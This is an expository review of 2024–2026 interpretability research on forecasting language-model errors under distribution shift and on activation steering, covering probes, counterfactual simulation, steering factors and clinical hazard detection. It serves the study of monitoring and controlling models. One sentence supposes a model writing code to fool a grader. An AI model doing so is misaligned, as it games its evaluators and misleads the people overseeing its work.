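3. **Copy those activations into a verified sentence.** A verified sentence is a familiar one that the model gets right. In "Mary and John were working at the school, and John decided to give a book to", the right answer is Mary, the first person named. If the copied activations really carry "second", the model should now answer "John".
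4. **Repeat and count.** The researchers make the same copy into k verified sentences and compute

score = (number of copies that give the expected answer) / k

If nine out of ten copies give the expected answer, the score is 0.9, and the forecast is that the answer about the poets is probably right. A low score suggests that the activations no longer carry the position in a form the later layers can use. The model must have reached its answer some other way, which is less likely to be reliable. The verified sentences differ in their names, places and objects, so averaging over them separates the variable's effect from that of everything else in the sentence.

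The method needs an expected answer, which can come from the model's own response or from the new sentence. Anyone who can work out the position from the sentence already knows the right answer and could mark the response without looking inside the model. Using the model's response avoids this problem, but a wrong response can then get a high score. If the model computed the wrong position and then used it in the normal way, every copy would still give the expected answer.

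A second method, value probing, takes less compute because it involves no copying. The researchers train a classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value, and use its confidence on a new input as the forecast. Confidence should drop when the activations fall between the values the classifier has learned, or far outside them.

### Scores after ten shifts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. The first was the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. The second was a set of probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using activations that the researchers had not chosen for their causal role. Some probes used activations at the last word of the prompt, and others used the "background" activations that remain after removing the causal variable.

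The table gives the best AUC from each kind of baseline for each shift, and counterfactual simulation in the version that compares whole answers.

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe chosen without causal knowledge | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Prices: typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
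| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Names: reworded prompt | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Cities: different language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam: different option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| Exam: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Withheld knowledge: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
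| Withheld knowledge: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation beat every baseline on eight of the ten shifts. It averaged 0.862, compared with 0.723 for the best single baseline. Even if the best baseline were chosen separately for each shift, the average would be 0.798. Value probing was much less consistent, scoring 0.870 on the typing errors but 0.611 on the Chinese names.

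One of the two losses came on exam questions with new option labels, where a probe did slightly better. The causal model for that task covers only the multiple-choice format, not how the network works out a question in law or algebra. The other loss came on the longer Harry Potter passages, where the model's own confidence was clearly better. But the version of the confidence score that did best there scored 0.491, no better than guessing, when the researchers reworded the prompt.

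The method that scores best on familiar inputs does not always score best on unfamiliar ones. On ordinary price questions, the probe on the prompt's last word scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the questions used a different currency, the probe scored 0.627 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.856.

The advantage also grew with the size of the shift. In one version of the cities task, the prompt contained two examples from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and its confidence predicted correctness about as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the best confidence score fell to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

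Identifying which answers to doubt did not make the model more robust. Its accuracy on the reworded names prompt was still 71%. But a user could discard the doubtful answers, leaving a more accurate set.

### Does the causal role make the difference?

Counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines in both its procedure and the activations it uses, so its higher scores do not by themselves show that causal knowledge helped. For a cleaner comparison, Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of correctness probe on different activations. Across the six shifts in names, prices and cities, probes on the causal variables averaged 0.81, compared with 0.70 for probes on the prompt's last word and 0.68 for probes on background activations. In the other two tasks, the causal variable is at the last word, so the comparison can't separate them. The causal variable's location seems to matter,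 though the background probe did better than the causal one on the reworded names prompt.

However, some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect, passing interchange interventions almost perfectly, but were poor at forecasting which answers would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A variable is useful for forecasting errors only if the model sometimes fails to compute it.

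All the results after a shift come from one model with 8 billion weights, on tasks whose mechanism was already at least partly known. Huang and colleagues interpret these results to mean that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues found a counterexample in much smaller networks.

### Two rules that agree on every training string

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets in the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols:

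- The equal-count rule labels it true if o(n) = c(n).
- The nested rule labels it true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like `(())`, or met neither condition, like `(()`. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as `)(`, which have equal counts but are not properly nested. A network labels all of these strings true if it follows the equal-count rule and false if it follows the nesting rule.

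The networks had one to three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer, and differed in weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), random starting weights and the order of their training data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they handled the new strings very differently. Of the 66 networks that followed the equal-count rule perfectly, 61 had one layer. Only three networks followed the nested rule perfectly, although many two- and three-layer networks came close. Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, used neither rule on the new strings. They answered true whenever the first symbol was an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half the negative examples there wrong.

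Li and colleagues report accuracy as the share of new strings that a network labels false. This measures which rule the network follows rather than its robustness, because nothing in the training data makes the nested rule the right one.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

The networks give their label at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at which brackets each attention head attended to from there. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened up to that point. In)(, only the third position is a violation:

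| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation? | No | No | Yes | No |

A head tracks violations on a string if its attention separates the violations from the other positions, whichever group gets more attention. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. The two main types were violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to the violations, and sign-matching heads, which attend to violations only if the last position is a violation and otherwise attend to the other positions. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation, so a violation-detecting head would focus on that bracket and a sign-matching head on the other three.

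Counting is enough to label the familiar strings correctly, so when a network tracked violations on them, the researchers guessed that it was following the nested rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings labelled most of the new strings false, as predicted. But only 68% of the networks that labelled most new strings false had such a head, so the prediction missed the other 32%.

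They also tested forecasts on networks they had not used to fit the predictors. They again measured AUC, this time for distinguishing networks in the nested cluster from the rest.

| Information used for the forecast | Other networks with a mix of settings | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
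| Its depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The first column offers little support for interpretability, because someone who had trained similar networks before could make the best forecast from the training settings, without looking inside the network. When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, however, the training settings were almost useless, while the attention patterns still gave a moderately good forecast. The general statistics, which include how much attention goes to the end of the string, did as well as the hierarchical heads, so the interpretable pattern was not the only part of the attention that carried information about the rule.

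### A head that works against the rule it forecasts

Networks with hierarchical heads do not always use them to apply the nested rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any violation tracking but leaves the rest of the network intact. This made behaviour on the new strings less nested in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but more nested in networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads were suppressing the nested rule, even though they were just as strongly associated with it as the violation-detecting heads.

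The researchers repeated the test on one head at a time, and also ran it using each head's average attention pattern instead of equal attention. Changing single heads generally had weaker effects, but in the same direction. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, had already used the same kind of bracket task and reported that observation alone could predict behaviour on new inputs.

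The opposite effects depend on classifying heads by their attention on the new strings. When the researchers classified them by attention on familiar strings, the information used for the forecast, ablating either type tended to reduce nested behaviour. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. The clearest cases of suppression therefore involve heads that nobody could have identified with certainty before the shift.

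Li and colleagues suggest two explanations for why a network that follows the nested rule can contain sign-matching heads that interfere with it. The heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or they may work properly on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. Under either explanation, a head could be a sign that the network follows the rule even if the head doesn't help apply it. Li and colleagues doubt that the heads are left over from an early stage of training, because weight decay should remove leftovers, and these heads were more common in networks trained with it.

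The ablations also showed that a component's effect on familiar inputs can be a poor predictor of its effect on new ones. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often had large effects on the new strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The researchers think the networks may have backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, a researcher who saw no change after ablating a head on familiar inputs could be badly wrong to conclude that the head wouldn't matter after a shift.

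### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study on 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" Each had six layers and about 19 million weights, and they differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb was also the main clause's auxiliary, so the rules "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main clause's auxiliary" both gave the right question.

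The new sentences separated the two rules. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that moves the main auxiliary begins its question with "Does", while one that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Doesn't". The researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, just before the question began, put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 of the 79 networks.

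Networks with the head were more likely to move the main auxiliary in new sentences, but this forecast was weaker than the one for brackets. Of the networks with the head, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary, and these made up 85% of all the networks that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks mostly moved the main auxiliary, so predicting this for every network would have been right about 67% of the time. Familiar sentences can't show whether a head selects the main auxiliary or just the first one, because in those sentences they are the same word.

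Ablating these heads had almost no effect. It changed how often the networks used the main-auxiliary rule by an average of between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points, depending on the kind of ablation, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads predicted the behaviour but neither supported nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the suppression in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

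### One model or many

The two forecasts predict different things. Counterfactual simulation estimates which of a single network's answers are more likely to be right. It needs a causal model of the task, the location of the variable and a run of the network on the new input. Because it needs that run, it is closer to a warning about an answer the network has already given than to a forecast. It also takes a lot of compute, since the network has to produce an answer for every verified sentence.

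Li and colleagues predicted a network's general rule before giving it any of the new strings. But to establish that hierarchical heads and the nested rule are correlated, they needed many comparable networks whose behaviour on those strings was known. Someone studying a single large language model usually doesn't have such a set, so they might find a head that looks hierarchical and be unable to tell whether it is a good sign, a bad sign or irrelevant.

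This difference helps to reconcile the two results. Huang and colleagues' non-causal probes relied on correlations between activations and correct answers, which a change in the inputs could break. For example, a probe on the last word of the names prompt fell from 0.822 on familiar sentences to 0.444 on the reworded ones. Li and colleagues used a correlation that holds across networks, and they measured the heads only on familiar strings, so a change in the strings doesn't affect their measurements. A change in how the networks were trained can weaken this correlation, and the AUC did fall from 0.85 to 0.73 for unseen training settings. A forecaster apparently doesn't need causal knowledge if they have a tested correlation and good reason to expect it to hold in the case they are forecasting. Causal knowledge is more valuable when the change in conditions might break the correlation.

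Researchers are also trying both kinds of forecast on image recognition. *Inside-Out* uses circuits, meaning the causal interactions among a network's internal representations, to estimate how well vision transformers will perform after a shift, without labels for the new images. It proposes one measure for choosing among models before deployment and another for monitoring a deployed model.

In both 2025 studies, the researchers knew what to look for, which is rarely true in real deployments. Huang and colleagues had a causal model of each task, and Li and colleagues had designed the data around two known rules. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want researchers to use interpretability to anticipate failures that nobody has thought of. In their hypothetical example, researchers find that a translation model's features for profession and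 gender are entangled, so they write test sentences about female doctors before anyone has seen the model get such a sentence wrong. Lee and colleagues judge that no common family of methods is yet falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate attention as failing all three criteria, which seems too harsh on prediction given the bracket networks.

### Forecasts without a known mechanism

A large test in August 2026 came closer to these open-ended conditions, and its results were discouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function had misleading parameter names, and renaming them should prevent the error. The system measures the effect of each edit by sampling 30 new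 responses, so forecasts of that effect can be checked.

The forecaster was another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some forecasters could also make five calls to a tool that reads the activations of the model under study. The tool was either a sparse autoencoder or one of two that describe activations in ordinary language. Forecasters with any of these tools did no better than those that only read the conversation. This held for two models under study and three families of forecaster, even after attempts to get the forecasters to use the tools better.

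The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, one tool's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the forecaster. The output nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the forecaster could usually see both in the conversation. It almost never indicated whether the feature caused the behaviour, which was what the forecaster needed to know.

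This fits Huang and colleagues' emphasis on causes, because counterfactual simulation intervenes on the activations while these tools only read them. But the comparison is loose, because the edited prompts were variations on the original conversation, which may not be a large distribution shift, and most of the behaviours were simple. Karvonen and colleagues think activation-reading tools may do better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, but they do not find the failure on simple cases encouraging.

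They had more success when they trained two models on thousands of measured outcomes to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The trained models also became much better at judging whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, although their training had not included such cases. The models improved without anyone producing an account of their internals.

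## Why can a variable be read from a network and still fail to steer it?

Karvonen and colleagues' forecasters could rarely tell from activations what caused a behaviour, and the same difficulty limits control. Suppose a layer carries a yes-or-no variable in two activations, and the later layers use only one of them. A probe can read the variable perfectly from the unused activation, but adding to that activation won't change the output.

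Most directions in a real network have some effect, and its size and even its sign vary between inputs. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) splits this effect into three factors that researchers can measure separately.

### What determines the effect of steering

A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. To measure a concept, Shafran and Geva choose tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and add up their probabilities. They then derive how much adding a vector *v* to the activations at one layer changes this total, assuming the change is small.

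1. The later layers turn the change in activations into a change in logits, which is approximately a = Jv. The matrix J lists how strongly each logit responds to each activation on this particular input.
2. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average. The probability of token i changes by about pᵢ(aᵢ − ā), where ā is the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.
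3. Let rᵢ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The concept's total probability then changes by about Σ rᵢpᵢ(aᵢ − ā), which is the covariance of r and a under the probabilities p.
4. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in the concept's probability ≈ σₚ(a) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, a)

The term σₚ(a) is the vector's capacity, meaning how unevenly the vector changes the logits of tokens that have a real chance of appearing. Capacity is zero if the vector has no effect on the later layers' output, or if it raises every logit equally.

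The term σₚ(r) is the concept's responsiveness. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's probability before steering. Responsiveness is highest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain.

The correlation, called the alignment, is positive if the vector raises the concept's tokens relative to their competitors and negative if it raises the competitors more.

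Suppose the next token can only be "green", "blue" or "red", and the concept is "green". One vector raises the logit of "green" by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If "green" starts at a probability of 0.3, the average logit change is 0.3, so its probability rises by about 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. If it starts at 0.01, its probability rises by about 0.01. Another vector raises the logit of "green" by 1 and that of "blue" by 2, so its effect on the probability of "green" also depends on how likely "blue" was.

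| Logit changes (green, blue, red) | Starting probabilities | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Estimated change in "green" | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1 | +0.21 | +0.24 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.70, 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.46 | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.67 | +0.18 | +0.14 |

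The last two rows have identical logit changes, but "green" becomes less likely in one and more likely in the other. When "blue" already has a high probability, raising its logit takes probability away from "green". The estimates have the right sign but are inexact because a logit change of 1 is not small. In a real network, J also depends on the input, so the same vector may not produce the same logit changes.

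### Tests on four language models

Shafran and Geva measured the three factors in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 50 concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. They used two methods to look for each concept's direction, a trained linear probe and difference in means, which subtracts the average activations on neutral texts from the average on texts that express the concept.

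The later layers were sensitive to a median of only 23 to 47 effective directions in activation space, depending on the model, or about 1% of the total. Linear probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, and difference-in-means directions had 90% more. A probe is trained to separate the texts, so it can rely on directions that have little effect on the later layers.

Responsiveness also tightly limited steering. As long as the steered text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Steering along random directions gave much the same result, which suggests that the limit comes mainly from the context.

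To study alignment, the researchers separately calculated the direction that would most increase a concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were nearly perpendicular. A direction from another context had less than 10% of the alignment of that context's own best direction there, and at most 40% in later layers.

One of their examples is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They added a direction for green at different positions and measured the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Intervening on the earlier word had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large as intervening at the final position, even though it was seven positions further back.

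The main experiment tested steering the models on 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the results by whether each factor was high or low. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that adding a concept's direction suppressed the concept. Some of this follows from the algebra, because the factors multiply to give the estimated effect, but the experiment also shows that the estimate is still a good guide to actual interventions. The experiment covered concepts that particular words express, whereas a quality such as honesty may have no such list of words.

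The researchers also used this result to build causal probes, which are linear probes restricted to the directions with the highest average capacity. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes improved the median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, causal probes often steered about as well as difference in means, a simpler method.

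Distribution shift can therefore break steering even when reading still works. A probe keeps working if the variable is still represented in the same place in the activations. Steering also requires the later layers to respond as before and the competing tokens to have similar probabilities, and both can change with the prompt. A researcher can calculate these three factors for a new input only by running the network on it.

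### The angle between detection and control

If the direction that detects a behaviour differs from the one that controls it, the angle between them might show how hard the behaviour is to steer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examined this idea in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights.

The researchers began with a behaviour that was easy to steer. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. The researchers subtracted the output weights for the code marker from those for the opening brace of plain JSON, which gave them a direction. The activations' position along this direction distinguished the two formats. Adding the direction in the last few layers removed the markers from every answer, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

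The other behaviour was inventing facts. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, the model usually made one up. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones. But adding the difference-in-means direction, which separated them just as well, made the model refuse less often. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times didn't change how often it refused.

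The researchers then compared detection directions with a refusal direction, built from the output weights for words such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Detection (from output weights) and refusal | 0.12 |
| Detection (difference in means) and refusal | −0.06 |
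| The two detection directions | 0.11 |

The angle is hard to interpret because, as the last row shows, two directions can both detect invented things almost perfectly and still be nearly perpendicular to each other. There is therefore no single detection direction to compare with refusal. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are also typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

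Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between the detecting and steering directions does not predict whether steering will work. When they built a detector for formatting from activations, it too was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled formatting. A small Llama model with a cosine of 0.20 already refused every question about invented things. Formatting, the easy case, differed from refusal in how well the steering direction also detected the behaviour, with an AUC close to 1 for formatting and about 0.7 for refusal. A researcher can check this only after finding a direction that steers. The cosine's failure to predict steering fits the three-factor account, because the angle between two vectors leaves out the later layers and the context.

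The paper's evidence of failed control is less complete than its title suggests. The detection direction from output weights partly worked, reducing invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Galeone and colleagues then rotated this direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, such as a treaty that never existed. It caused one error among 55 questions about real things. But this test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier trial on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18, so the rotation may have contributed little.

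### Directions that suppress what they detect

The difference-in-means direction for invented things pushed the model the wrong way, and this may not be rare. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that detect a concept well but consistently suppress it when added. They studied individual attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The five concepts were truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-term thinking and willingness to accept correction.

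The researchers steered with one head at a time, using only heads that detected the concept well, usually with an AUC above 0.85. For each model and concept, they picked three heads with strong inverted effects and three with strong normal effects, giving 45 of each. One inverted direction in a Qwen model detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking. Because the heads were selected for their strong effects, the equal numbers are not an estimate of how common inversion is.

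Torop and colleagues could usually identify an inverted direction without generating any text. They steered one head and measured whether activations in later heads moved towards or away from the concept. They averaged this measurement over the later heads that detect the concept and called the result a spoof score. The score distinguished inverted from normal directions with an AUC of 0.91, and checking only whether it was negative gave 82% accuracy.

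Torop and colleagues then applied the score to an established method that steers many of the best-detecting heads together, always in the direction that detection indicates. Reversing the steering direction for heads with negative scores improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. Inversion is therefore common enough to affect ordinary steering. They regard the movement in later heads as a sign of inversion, not an explanation of it, so why some heads behave this way is still unknown.

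### A clinical test of reading and steering

In medicine, a dangerous error could go uncorrected even when a probe can detect it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which physicians judged 144 to contain a hazard that needed action. They found that Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model recognised 65 of the 144, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 98.2%.

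The researchers tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can adjust. The other three used Qwen. The table shows each method's best reported setting.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
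| Raising 20 sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Patching at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

Adjusting the hazard concepts was no better than adjusting random ones. The best setting removed these concepts, which is odd because the aim was to make the model notice more hazards. The two methods with a net benefit are nearly the same, since both add the average difference between detected and missed hazards, in neighbouring layers.

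The random controls only partly support the steering vector. At a strength of 1, the steering vector corrected five hazards and lost five, while a random vector corrected seven and lost seven. At a strength of 5, the steering vector had a net gain of ten cases and the random vector had a net loss of six. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test the random control at a strength of 10, where the steering vector did best. They also tested the steering vector on the same hazards they had used to build it, so its score may be too high. The comparison includes only hazards, so it doesn't show whether steering caused more false alarms on benign cases.

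The probe's score may also partly reflect who wrote each case. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. Labelling every physician-written case a hazard and the rest benign would be right for about 91.7% of the hazards and 73.4% of the benign cases. That gives an AUC of (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83 without any medical knowledge.

But the source can't account for the whole score. An AUC of 0.982 means the probe misranked only about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case. Even if all these errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which physicians wrote both cases, the AUC for those pairs would still be about 0.93. So the probe must have used something besides the source, though that may have been little more than vocabulary. Its AUC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where the activations mostly reflect which words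 occur. A probe trained on physicians' labels can learn to connect words with danger even if the model never does.

Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, which they calculate by subtracting the share of hazards detected from the probe's AUC. These are different measures, and the share detected depends heavily on how one reads the model's replies. The researchers searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the share detected from 45% to 73%, so the model had recommended action in about half of the supposed misses. The steering vector may partly encode this difference in phrasing, because the researchers built it by comparing supposed misses with detections.

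The sparse autoencoder result is the weakest evidence of the four. The researchers trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per feature. The features were far from sparse, with an average of 1,455 active on each token. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention. But the random control changed no answers either, so the intervention may have been too weak to test anything.

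The study shows that a simple intervention can fail to correct a model even when a probe has a high AUC. It provides much weaker evidence that the model recognised nearly every hazard and failed to act. It did not test distribution shift, because the probes and corrections all used the same 400 cases.

### When the reading transfers and the steering fails

Two other studies did test a reading on new kinds of input. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined medical exam questions that a Llama model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. The signal was weak but statistically reliable. A probe trained on the medical questions also carried over to science and mathematics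 questions, with a balanced accuracy of 61.4%, against 50% for guessing.

Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 medical questions, and none improved accuracy. Steering also failed on the science questions. The same code did steer refusals, so a programming error is unlikely. Removing the failure direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The failure direction therefore seems to overlap with activity required for correct answers, so changing it could do harm as well as good. A related probe could still help identify answers the model should withhold.

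*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) examines the distinction between gains or losses that are still on paper and those that have been realised, as when someone sells a share. This distinction affects how much risk people take. A direction in a small Gemma model separated the two situations, including in prompts written by a different language model. Yet steering along this direction left the median wager unchanged at every strength, and the average wager rose slightly whether the researchers steered towards "realised" or "paper".

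The model may not use this variable when it decides how much to bet, which would explain the result without a failure of steering. Across matched prompts, the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the size of the wager. But the vector also had little effect when the model only had to label each situation as realised or paper. Steering towards "realised" raised the share of that label from 14% to 20%, which suggests that the vector gave only weak control even over the variable itself.

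Detection and steering can still be related despite these cases. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared them across six models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured how separable two opposite answers were by dividing the squared distance between their average activations by the variation within each group. This ratio correlated strongly with how well steering worked (r = 0.76), and the correlation hardly changed when they allowed for differences between datasets or layers.

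The choice of measure may explain part of the contrast. AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once two groups no longer overlap, so it can't show how far apart they are beyond that point, whereas the ratio keeps growing. In artificial data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, a high ratio also indicated that difference in means had recovered it accurately. Their tests used only multiple-choice questions from the same datasets used to compute the steering vectors, so the result may not hold under distribution shift.

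### Steering on new kinds of input

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of steering under distribution shift. It used 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. It measured steerability, which is how fast the logit of the desired answer rises relative to the other answer's as the steering vector gets stronger. Even without a shift, steerability varied greatly between questions, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the questions. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", although the training examples were balanced between the two.

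To create a shift, the researchers added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, however, they worked less well on the changed prompts, and transfer tended to be worse the more the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This is a practical problem because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that a model would not otherwise show.

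The new instructions must have caused this loss by altering how the later layers responded to the vector, much as Shafran and Geva found when they moved directions between contexts. Low responsiveness cannot explain the loss, because it reduces changes in probability, and Tan and colleagues measured changes in logits, which the network computes before probabilities.

Later studies have made larger changes to the task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, then used them on summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, including writing in the second person and organising a text under headers, while others, such as tweet style, became stronger. Different language models scored the two settings on different scales, so some of the apparent change may come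 from the scoring.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of where a steering vector comes from from the effect of where it is applied. The prompts contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it, and steering was meant to make the model mention the cue in its written reasoning. This worked reliably only in the largest of three models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, where it raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on one set of questions, 10 on another and 6 on a third.

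Steering vectors built from other cues or question sets worked about as well as vectors built for the test itself. The size of a vector's effect depended mainly on the questions it was applied to. In a Qwen model, some vectors had almost no effect on the questions they came from but worked on a different set. A vector's effect in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another, even when the vector transfers well. Across four types of cue, the accuracy of a probe for mentioning the cue was unrelated to how well steering worked.

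Steering can also keep working under distribution shift. *DiMaS* (2026) steers models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, for example to make the robot move more slowly. Vectors learned from many tasks had a more consistent effect than vectors learned from one, and they still worked on tasks left out of their training. In the hardest transfer, to a separate collection of tasks, the average speed still changed in the intended direction, but the change was not statistically significant.

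A vector may also transfer without controlling what its name suggests. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones, so the vectors had partly been promoting particular words instead of the correct answer. With the original labels, these two effects would have looked the same.

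Evidence under distribution shift is scarcest for steering's side effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examines whether steering leaves closely related behaviour intact after the inputs change, and reports that earlier work had almost never tested this.

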